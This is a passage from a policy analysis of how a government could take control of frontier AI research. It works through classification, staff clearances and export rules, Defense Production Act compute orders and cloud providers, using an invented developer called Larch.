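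Codebreaking research offers limited evidence on whether AI research is becoming classified. In July 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, with full technical details and working code. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

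A count of papers would have shown a sharp change within five months. But nobody had deployed HAWK, while millions of people depend on the systems in the December announcement, so a careful researcher would treat the two differently even without official advice. The public statement doesn't reveal whether officials could have forbidden publication or only advised against it. As far as is publicly known, the government had influence over this disclosure, but the companies kept control.

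The episode also shows that an outside count can lag behind events. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the companies and the government had been going on since the summer. The first official announcement came on 2 December. Missing papers are hard to notice when nobody outside knows the research took place.

#### Buildings, job notices and contracts

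Classified research needs guarded rooms, separate computers and staff to run them. A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need far more. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* examines what security, infrastructure and staffing it would take. Outsiders could look for building permits, tenders for shielded rooms and job notices for managers of classified computer systems. No public totals exist for these at AI developers, so observers would first have to establish what was normal.

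These signs all have ordinary explanations. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon needs secure rooms for its support staff, even if it does no secret research. Developers also have reason to protect their ideas from theft. RAND (2026) has extended its security framework for model weights to the protection of algorithms, and a company that followed such advice might, for purely commercial reasons, build something that looked like a military laboratory. Job notices are more useful if they describe the work. A notice that says "support classified customers" is consistent with a sale, while one that says "conduct classified research on training methods" would be evidence of the fourth grade.

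Contracts are the most direct evidence of who may publish. Security clauses are routine in defence work, and most of them protect only information that the government supplies or pays for. An observer who obtains a contract can check how far its publication clause extends. If Larch needs approval only to publish results from the army's project, it has given up the right to disclose just those results. If the clause covers anything about the model family, the government also controls the publication of research that Larch paid for itself, which Executive Order 13526 can't achieve alone. Such clauses would be excellent evidence, but the most restrictive ones are the least likely to become public.

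### The Progressive case

A state with legal authority to keep knowledge secret may still fail to do so if private people can assemble that knowledge themselves. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees and gathering public information. He described them in an article for *The Progressive*, an American political magazine. The department sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication.

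The government conceded that the underlying information was public but argued, as Zhang and Henderson recount, that the danger came from explaining in one article ideas that nobody had yet published together. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The article went unpublished for about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article. *Restricted Research*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine violates freedom of speech.

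The government won an injunction against the magazine, but the secret still got out because other people could research it in libraries. By suing, the government also signaled that the article was accurate, since officials would probably not have gone to court over a bomb design that was wrong. This is one reason for the rule against commenting on secrets that have already appeared in public.

The result may not fully apply to AI. The government's legal position would be weaker, since no statute covers training methods as the Atomic Energy Act covers bombs, but its practical position could be stronger. Morland needed only interviews and public documents, whereas some training methods can be found only through thousands of expensive experiments. Anyone who learned such a method would also need a lot of compute to use it, much as Morland's readers would have needed nuclear material. Secrecy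 might therefore last longer than it did in 1979, unless the secret is how to get by with less compute.

An AI developer with large defence contracts and methods it wants to keep from competitors also has much less reason to object to classification than a magazine, which wants to publish and may even benefit from a public fight over censorship. If the developer agreed to classification, there would be no lawsuit to alert outsiders. The absence of a case like *The Progressive* is therefore weak evidence that no AI research has been classified.

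### Methods that others can rediscover

How long classification keeps a method out of other hands depends on how many groups are looking for it and how many of them the law can restrain. As an illustration, imagine that five groups outside Larch could find its method, and that each has a 20% chance of doing so in a given year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is:

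1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose three of the five groups are American and the government stops them from working on the problem. The chance that at least one group makes the discovery within a year falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, because two foreign groups continue. Over two years it is 59%. Classification does less if it only stops the American groups from publishing, since they can still make the discovery and somebody may leak or steal it.

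The independence assumption can make secrecy look more or less effective than it is. AI researchers read the same papers and change employers, so once one group is close, the others may be close too. But if all five lack the same crucial idea, they may all stay stuck for years. The example also treats the groups' chances as fixed, although better AI models may make every group faster.

The December cryptography announcement is evidence of rediscovery. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, while testing unreleased models. Had the government silenced only one company, the other would still have had its own findings. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that conclusion because officials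 reportedly asked them to pause such work. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The timing of discoveries at two well-funded American companies with similar models is also a poor guide to how soon a laboratory elsewhere would succeed.

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worried instead that China could steal the companies' work. Secrecy is better suited to that problem. A thief gets the complete method, whereas a rival who has to rediscover it must also run the experiments that fail. Even a year's delay could be valuable if defenders use it to replace vulnerable systems. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027.

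Classification after publication achieves much less. In July 2026 the law firm Paul, Weiss warned that government action after a model's release may fail if the model is open source or its essential methods are already known. The same applies to a method that a company has described at a conference or that departing employees have taken to three competitors. An official could still forbid Larch to discuss the method, which would move the right to disclose it to the state, but people outside the company would still know it.

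A state that wanted to keep a widely discoverable method from spreading would also have to restrain laboratories in other countries. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a treaty that would do this by sorting certain AI research into controlled and banned categories, whose boundaries an international secretariat could revise. Governments would have to agree on what to prohibit and find a way to detect secret violations. If negotiations over these categories were published, they would warn outsiders unusually early, because states would not gain the right to decide what is disclosed until they had signed the treaty and written it into their own laws.

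## Clearances and vetting for laboratory staff

After a government classifies research, it has to decide who may work on it. In the United States, this takes three separate decisions.

A personnel clearance is an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a given level. The director of national intelligence oversees security vetting across the federal government, according to *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the director's office. For staff at private companies, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates applicants, issues the clearances, and then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records for new risks. Applicants must be US citizens.

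A facility clearance covers the company itself. The same agency examines who owns and runs the company and whether foreigners could influence it, and the senior managers need clearances of their own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, usually because a contract requires access to secrets.

Need-to-know is decided separately for each piece of information. Someone with a top-secret clearance may read a top-secret file only if whoever is responsible for the file decides that the person needs it for official work. If Larch wins a secret army contract and the agency clears the company and twelve of its engineers, the army's project officer may still show the test results to only three of them.

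### Four kinds of vetting

News reports use the word "vetting" for practices that leave very different people in charge.

| Practice | Who can turn a researcher down | What that researcher may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Company screening | The company | Work for another developer |
| Government help with screening | The company, on an agency's advice | Whatever the company allows |
| Clearances for government contracts | An agency | Everything except the secret work |
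| Required clearance for frontier research | An agency | No frontier research at any developer |

When Larch screens its own staff, it can hire someone who did badly in the check. Government help with vetting doesn't formally change that. Memorandum 11, which the White House issued in June, tells agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies and lists help with vetting as an option. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes how such help could work. An agency could investigate selected staff without issuing clearances and share what it found, leaving the company to decide. Or the company could submit names and get back only "pass" or "fail" for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. Chemical plants once had to screen people in a similar way, and that programme found at least ten with suspected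 links to terrorism.

A "fail" given without reasons is hard to overrule. Larch wouldn't know whether the agency had found a spy or an outdated record about somebody with the same name, and few executives would risk overruling the result. The company would formally keep the decision, but the agency would largely make it in practice. To tell whether this was happening, an observer would need to know whether any developer had ever kept a person who failed.

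With contract clearances, the agency has the final say only over who works on the contract. If it refuses one of Larch's twelve engineers, she can return to work on the company's next commercial model.

Required clearance removes that alternative, so it is the only one of these practices that gives the state a veto over who builds the models. The agency couldn't force Larch to hire anyone, but it could bar any researcher from training frontier models, which would give it partial control over the decision to train. It could also withdraw a clearance later, and a researcher who had criticised the government might reasonably worry about that. If the rule covered facilities too, the agency could stop all of a company's frontier work by withdrawing the company's clearance.

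Courts would offer limited protection to staff denied a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base had lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the denial. No known published American rule makes clearance a general condition of frontier AI research.

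### Deemed exports

Export law gives the government a narrower veto, which covers only foreign staff. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. A chip company in Texas needs the same permission to show a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on its staff as to send the design to China. The rule generally treats permanent residents like citizens.

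Companies manage these risks with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Most employees can then work normally, and the company applies for licences for the few who need controlled material.

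Staff access to controlled technology is harder to track with an unreleased AI model because nobody can list the model's contents in advance. A chip company knows which files contain controlled designs, but a model writes new text on request, and some of its answers may be controlled technology even if the model itself isn't. Internal versions are usually more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. An engineer testing whether such a model can help make a chemical weapon might receive controlled information if it can. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log what employees ask and what the model answers, whereas other industries log only which files people open.

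Each licence application covers one employee, who has to stay away from the controlled work while officials consider the application. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Separate rules on military technology are stricter. Their general policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to keep those employees out of weapons-related testing altogether.

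These rules don't affect most of a foreign researcher's job, since they depend on what information the person receives. But if the government controls access to the model itself, as it did in the June letter that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, a foreign researcher needs official permission to use the model she is helping to build.

### A proposal to bar foreign staff

Before the June letter, Trump administration officials considered a much broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees of American laboratories from access to frontier models, but industry resistance kept it out of that month's executive order, according to Just Security, which cites The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI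 depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, The State of AI reports in *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

The reported episode suggests that in spring 2026 the companies could still defeat a rule they thought would ruin them. It also shows that officials had considered such a rule before the dispute over Anthropic's safeguards. The next proposal would deserve more weight if it came with a draft text or an agency assigned to enforce it.

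The companies had good reason to resist. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes people who have become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign nationals is lower.

The number of researchers a strict rule would exclude depends on whom it treats as foreign. Suppose 140 of Larch's 200 researchers were born or educated abroad, and of those, 60 are citizens, 40 are permanent residents and 40 have temporary visas. A ban that followed the usual export rules would exclude the 40 visa holders, a fifth of the research staff. A clearance requirement would also exclude the permanent residents, bringing the total to two-fifths, before the agency had examined anyone's character. The loss to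 Larch would be greater if one of the excluded people was the only person who understood part of the training system.

China would be the obvious beneficiary of a ban on foreign staff. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% had a first degree from China, up from 29% five years earlier, according to the research group MacroPolo. Just Security argues that a ban would push these researchers towards foreign competitors. Some would probably go to Europe or take other jobs in America, so China would gain less than American developers lost. A ban would also stop some spies, but nationality is a crude way to find the few people who would spy, because citizens can do so too.

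American rules already contain a more precise test than nationality. One provision lets certain recipients of military technology share it with foreign staff after checking them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. This takes more work than reading a passport, but it examines what could lead a person to pass on secrets.

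### A private version of the clearance system

In a 2024 report, RAND defined five levels of security for AI developers. Security Level 5, the highest, could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers and spies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach this level and lists personnel security among the things needed. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading developers, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

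The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of vetting, based on how close a job brings someone to the most sensitive models.

- Everyone completes a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for government clearances fill in.
- Staff at the middle level report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
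- At the next level up, they also give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references.
- At the highest level, staff face intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Only they may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

The company rechecks people every 18 months at the lowest vetting level and every 13 months at the highest. Its chief security officer or site security manager approves the secure buildings, a job that government officials do for buildings holding government secrets. The company's highest vetting level takes the place of a government clearance, so the company makes every decision about who may work on the models.

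The system could make a later transfer easier, though. The questionnaires, levels and guarded rooms would already exist, and a government would only need to replace the company's security chief with one of its own officials. Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt that private vetting is enough, because companies can't search government records, and they leave open whether developers will need official help or new legislation. SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a web version of one requirement, lists a formal government partnership as the option with the strongest assurance.

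Employment law gives companies another reason to want official help. When a California employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the candidate must consent and can ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a suspected spy the counterintelligence file. The company would avoid that problem if the government kept the file and sent only a recommendation, but then neither the company nor the rejected candidate could check the evidence.

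Official vetting would also be slow. Mitch and colleagues note that the clearance agency already had a substantial backlog. An agency with a year-long queue could determine how fast a laboratory grew, even if it never refused anyone.

### Companies protecting themselves from spies

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

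The simpler explanation for companies hiring security experts is that they want to prevent theft, though it could look like the security services moving into the laboratories. Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applications.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. According to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), federal prosecutors later charged one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, with planting it. They didn't state in the complaint what he meant to do with the recordings, so the case doesn't prove that a foreign state was involved.

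OpenAI identified the employee, called the FBI and fired him itself. The government decided whether to prosecute, as it would after a bank theft, and gained no say over whom OpenAI hired next. The case supports the view that the company was protecting itself, though supporters of stricter government vetting can also cite it.

Pressure from Congress may also lead AI companies to tighten their vetting. In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies, asking how they vetted staff and managed insider risk (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). The senators also asked whether the companies had policies for notifying the government of security threats (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A company that tightened its checks after such a letter might be worried about spies, Congress or both. According to ClearanceJobs, a site about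 careers that need clearances, Congress has also used the Intelligence Authorization Act to call for an AI security playbook covering clearance decisions and insider threats. Companies would not have to follow the playbook.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when the company and the government disagree about a person. A company protecting its secrets would want the government's information but keep the right to decide whom it hires. Developers have so far acted this way, building their own vetting systems, hiring former officials and resisting the bar on foreign staff, so self-protection is the better explanation for now. Employing former intelligence officers is very weak evidence of a transfer, since a developer would hire them whether or not the state meant to take control.

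### Thresholds worth watching

The share of research staff with clearances is informative only if the observer counts the people who train the company's main models and leaves out others, such as sales engineers who install models at the Pentagon. The observer should then compare the number who have clearances with the number who work on secret contracts. If Larch has 200 researchers and 20 of them work on army projects, 20 clearances are normal. If 150 have clearances and the army projects still employ 20, something other than those contracts probably explains the other 130.

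Developers don't publish these figures, but their job notices are public. US law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. A company that advertised ordinary research jobs for citizens only would be either breaking the law or following a government requirement. If several developers did so in the same month, that would be strong evidence of a requirement, perhaps an unannounced one.

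A refused clearance that ends a job is even stronger evidence, provided that the person had no role in secret work. The threshold is the first confirmed case in which such a researcher had to leave because an agency refused clearance, although the developer wanted to keep them. The OpenAI arrest doesn't meet it, because the company wanted the engineer gone. Outsiders might hear of such a case through a lawsuit or an angry former colleague, but by then the agency would already have the veto. Some people would also leave quietly to avoid public damage to their reputations.

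Mitch and colleagues point out that the clearance agency would need new authority and procedures before it could investigate laboratory staff without granting them clearances. A bill or budget request for such a programme would come before the first check, so it could give earlier warning. It would be only moderate evidence of a coming veto, because a government that only wanted to help companies catch spies would need the same programme. The evidence would be stronger if the text said that a company "may not grant access" without the agency's finding, rather than that it "may consider" the finding.

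Nationality rules are the easiest of these signs to confirm, because governments have to tell companies whom to exclude. The June letter was too narrow and too brief to count. A published regulation that required a licence for any foreign employee to use any model above a set capability would count.

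## Emergency government orders over computing power

Developers need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and they need compute again to run it for customers and retrain it. Compute isn't one of the five decision rights, but a state that decides who gets it can shape how developers use those rights without making any rule about AI models.

| Step | What the state does | Decision right that moves |
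|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Makes companies report large training runs and clusters | Disclose, but only towards the state |
| Paid reservation | Rents capacity under an ordinary contract | None, if the developer was free to refuse |
| Priority order | Puts its own work ahead of other customers' | Part of release; part of train, if a training run has to wait |
| Allocation | Decides which users get compute, including users other than itself | Train and release |
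| Seizure | Takes over the data centre | Train and release, plus use and change for any model it can run there |

A paid reservation and a priority order can involve the same chips at the same price, but Larch, the invented developer, can refuse only the reservation. Allocation goes further because the state also controls compute it doesn't want for itself, for instance by giving Larch's chips to a competitor.

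A government that seized computing hardware would still lack the skill to use it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, describes a hypothetical scenario in which coercion drives away a few crucial researchers, then investors and customers, leaving the government in control of a company that has fallen behind. The scenario assumes that the staff object strongly, which may not be true in a war, but it gives a government a reason to prefer the milder steps.

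### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main American law for directing industry in an emergency is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with controls on prices, wages and credit. A president who wanted to seize a data centre would therefore need a different law.

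Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its powers to compel companies. The government can give a contract a priority rating, and the supplier must then fulfil it before its other orders. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) describes such ratings as routine in defence purchasing, including for software and IT services. Under Commerce Department rules, a contractor with a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rating can reach a company that has no contract with the government.

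Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and it lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used that power since. Courts have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

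Before the government can allocate a material, the president must find that it is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing serious disruption and hardship in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This requirement could help outsiders notice an allocation order. Chips fit the word "material" more easily than rented computing time does, so a president might start with chips.

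Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The government must normally notify Congress when support for one purpose exceeds $50 million. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, more than double the roughly $13.1 billion Congress had provided since 2020, but the Congressional Research Service singles out chemicals, minerals and munitions in that request, not compute. The closest link to AI is electricity. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Act on grid and large-scale energy infrastructure. *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) connects them to the power supply for data centres. A loan to an AI developer could move decisions about models to the government if it came with conditions, whereas a subsidy for a transformer factory would not.

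Title VII covers information gathering and voluntary agreements, which let competitors make joint plans at the government's request with some protection from antitrust law. Frontier developers could, for example, agree to keep a shared reserve of chips for a national cyber emergency. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump made that finding about munitions and supply chains on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Such an agreement for AI would leave each developer's rights intact as long as the developer could withdraw without punishment.

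### The reporting rule of 2023

The US government has already applied the Defense Production Act to AI once. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Act. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training activities, the results of tests in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and who held the model's weights. Companies also had to report large computing clusters. The order set provisional reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

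A developer under this duty could still train any model it chose and withhold its results from the public, but it had to share them with the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished them when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which also ended the duty. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for developers to submit models voluntarily.

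The Cairo Review argues that the 2023 order made it normal to treat frontier models and large clusters as matters of national security. The order's revocation is evidence against a simple version of that view, in which each step makes the next one easier and none is undone. The government lost a reporting power it had held for 15 months, and no company had to win a lawsuit to end it. Still, Rozenshtein thinks the episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, yet a Republican administration threatened Anthropic with the much stronger powers of Title I in February 2026.

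### Powers that expire on 11 December

Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. A stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026) moved their expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, so in early December they were days from expiring. The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those votes were on funding the whole government, so they are weak evidence of how Congress regards the Act.

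The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a few provisions have no expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements and the section that protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract. During a lapse, the government could therefore still organise cooperation between developers but would have no basis in the Act for a new priority order.

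A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The committee in charge approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate still had no matching bill in August. An amendment proposed in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also limit control over civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

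The emergency requirement might restrain a president less than it seems, because presidents declare emergencies on their own authority, as Trump did over energy on his first day back in office. The time limit would matter more to developers. If the government took half of a developer's chips for a year, the developer could plan for their return, whereas under the present law the allocation has no fixed end.

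### Can the Act force a developer to supply a model on new terms?

No court has ruled on this. The Pentagon apparently dropped its threat against Anthropic in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The AP reported at the time that some experts thought using the Act this way would be unprecedented and open to challenge.

If the army wanted Larch's model without the clause that forbids autonomous weapons, the government would argue that it was asking for the same product under a different contract, since the weights and abilities would be identical. The allocation power lets the president set conditions, and a usage clause looks like one.

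Larch would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply products they don't ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly. Larch could add that the Supreme Court has become suspicious of sweeping powers drawn from vague statutes, and recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs on that ground.

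The Commerce Department can override both of those grounds for rejection. Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have also taken the view that they can compel companies to make unfamiliar products. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government on contract terms because the wording on allocation is so broad.

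The government's case is weaker if the model refuses the work and the army wants Larch to retrain it, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item", but Larch might answer that the First Amendment protects training choices as a form of expression. That question is unsettled. In a related dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The FBI relied on an older and vaguer law, so the precedent helps Larch only a little.

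Senator Elizabeth Warren objected on different grounds, saying Congress had not passed the Act to give officials tools "to extort American companies", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Even a legally doubtful threat can pressure a company, because refusing the order is a crime if it turns out to be valid. Larch's safest course would be to obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, but that can take days, and the army would have the model in the meantime.

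The rule about services a company doesn't perform also matters for compute. If Larch sells access to its model but never rents out bare chips, it has a good reason to reject a rated order for bare chips, but a much weaker reason to reject one for more of the model access it already sells.

### A priority order for 20% of a cluster

Suppose Larch has 100,000 chips. It uses 40,000 to serve customers and 40,000 to train its next model, and keeps 20,000 idle for busy days and breakdowns. A rated order requires Larch to run its current model for a cyber-defence agency for 90 days. The work needs 20,000 chips, or 20% of the cluster.

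| What the 20,000 chips were doing | Effect during the order | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Larch has no reserve | None, unless something breaks |
| Serving customers | Capacity for customers falls by half | Some customers move to a competitor |
| Training the next model | The run continues at half speed | The model is 45 days late |

If the chips were idle, Larch might even welcome the order, since the agency pays for machines that were earning nothing.

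If the chips were serving customers, the agency displaces 43.2 million chip-hours of that work over the 90 days, worth about $130 million at an invented price of $3 per chip-hour. The agency pays the usual price, so Larch's revenue may hardly change at first. But Larch could lose business later if, for example, a hospital that had to wait for answers in March signs with another supplier in April.

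The effect on training follows a simple rule, provided that a run slows in proportion to the chips it loses:

delay = share of the run's chips taken × length of the order

Losing half its chips for 90 days would delay the run by an estimated 45 days. The real delay could be longer, because engineers would have to reorganise the run, and some runs can't continue on half the hardware. If this one had to stop, the model would be 90 days late. According to jhallard, the leading laboratories overtake one another within weeks, so Larch could lose its lead with either delay.

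An order for 20% of a cluster can thus take none of the chips used for a training run, or half of them. If the order specifies only the work and the deadline, Larch chooses what to interrupt and can protect its next model by cutting service to customers instead. If an official specifies the training chips, that official is partly deciding when Larch trains. An observer can therefore learn more about who controls training from the order's wording than from the percentage.

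### What outsiders could see

News that a president has invoked the Defense Production Act is almost useless as a sign about AI unless the order or finding concerns chips, data centres or models. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam 2026) reported that Trump used the Act in October 2026 to increase oil production. That month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

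Financial support leaves the clearest records. *Defense Production Act*, on the budget site OpenOMB, shows an Energy Department account under the Act rising from $500 million to $910 million, and a footnote cites the April determinations. A priority order would not appear in such records, because the agency would pay for it from its normal purchasing budget. Individual orders rarely become public, although a federal committee reports on the use of Title I. A listed company might have to tell its investors if an order took a large share of its capacity, but possibly not until its next quarterly report.

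A delayed model launch is weak evidence that a government has diverted computing power, since models run late for many reasons. Late chip deliveries to several developers at once would be stronger evidence, particularly if a government cluster received chips from the same supplier in those months. jhallard estimates that diverting new chip orders takes months or years, while switching existing capacity to a new user can take weeks. A government in a hurry would therefore take existing capacity, which would give outsiders less time to notice.

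Electricity orders can affect compute without mentioning it. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an American emergency order in October 2026 allowed a power distributor to move "large-load customers" onto back-up supplies if needed. A data centre with enough generators would keep running, so the order limited grid power without giving anyone else control of the chips. An order would look more like control over AI if officials used it to cut off one developer's data centres and spare another's.

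The best early sign would be a presidential finding that AI chips or computing capacity are scarce and critical to national defence. A president must make this finding to allocate them lawfully, but not to subsidise power stations. In August 2026 the White House removed data centres from its list of critical technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. This is only slight evidence that officials had no plan to ration compute, because the list isn't a legal condition for using the Defense Production Act.

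### Data centres that the government builds for itself

A government can also get compute by building its own secure data centres, which are part of the roadmap ordered by Memorandum 11. If it adds new buildings, power and chips, developers lose nothing, and the government has less reason to commandeer private clusters later. Government construction alone is therefore weak evidence that an order over private compute is coming, and might be evidence against it.

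Chip purchases need to be checked separately, because a government can delay a developer's training run without touching its data centre. Suppose the developer Larch expects 50,000 new chips in March, but the government gives its own order a priority rating, so the manufacturer fills that order first. Larch's chips arrive in June, and its next training run is postponed by three months.

### Acting through the cloud company

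Many developers rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a state can send its order to the cloud company rather than to the developer. A cloud company's business is renting out computing capacity, so unlike Larch it can't reject a rated order on the ground that it doesn't sell bare chips. It would have to find the capacity, and the Act would protect it from damages if doing so meant breaking a contract with Larch. Larch might learn only that its supplier had less to rent. Larch would also have no order of its own to challenge, which would probably make a lawsuit harder.

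The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become "quasi-regulators", sharing control over releases with developers and the government. Amazon's part in the Fable 5 affair partly supports this, because its cloud business reportedly warned senior officials, but the government made the decision. Under the 2023 executive order, the government had also planned to use a different emergency law to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

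The largest cloud companies are also military contractors, which exposes them to another kind of pressure. When Hegseth announced that no contractor could do business with Anthropic, Rozenshtein agreed on a Lawfare podcast that this amounted to a secondary boycott, which means punishing a company through those who trade with it. Read literally, the announcement would have made Anthropic's cloud suppliers choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The official designation was much narrower, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, so the suppliers did not have to choose.

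This route doesn't work on a developer that owns its data centres, and it works slowly on one that rents from three suppliers and can move its work between them. Some cloud companies have also invested billions of dollars in the developers they supply, so they would have reasons to resist an order that hurt those developers.

An outsider who hears that a developer has lost rented capacity should check whether the supplier's other customers lost capacity too. If they all did, the likely cause is a general shortage or a large rated order. If only that developer did, and it was in a public dispute with the government, pressure on the supplier becomes a much more plausible cause.

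## Government ownership stakes in AI companies

A government can also try to gain power over an AI company by becoming a shareholder. What it gets depends on the terms, because a contract can split up the rights that normally come with a share:

- income: dividends, and the gain if the share price rises
- votes: a say in matters put to shareholders, such as a merger or the election of directors
- board seats: the power to appoint some of the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive
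- information: access to plans and accounts that other shareholders don't see
- vetoes: the power to block named decisions

Suppose Larch's founders sell the treasury a single share for $1. The share pays nothing but lets the treasury veto the publication of model weights. If the treasury instead held one of nine board seats, the other eight directors could outvote it, but it would hear about a new model months before the public.

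### Intel and U.S. Steel

The US government made two deals in 2025 that show how far ownership and control can come apart.

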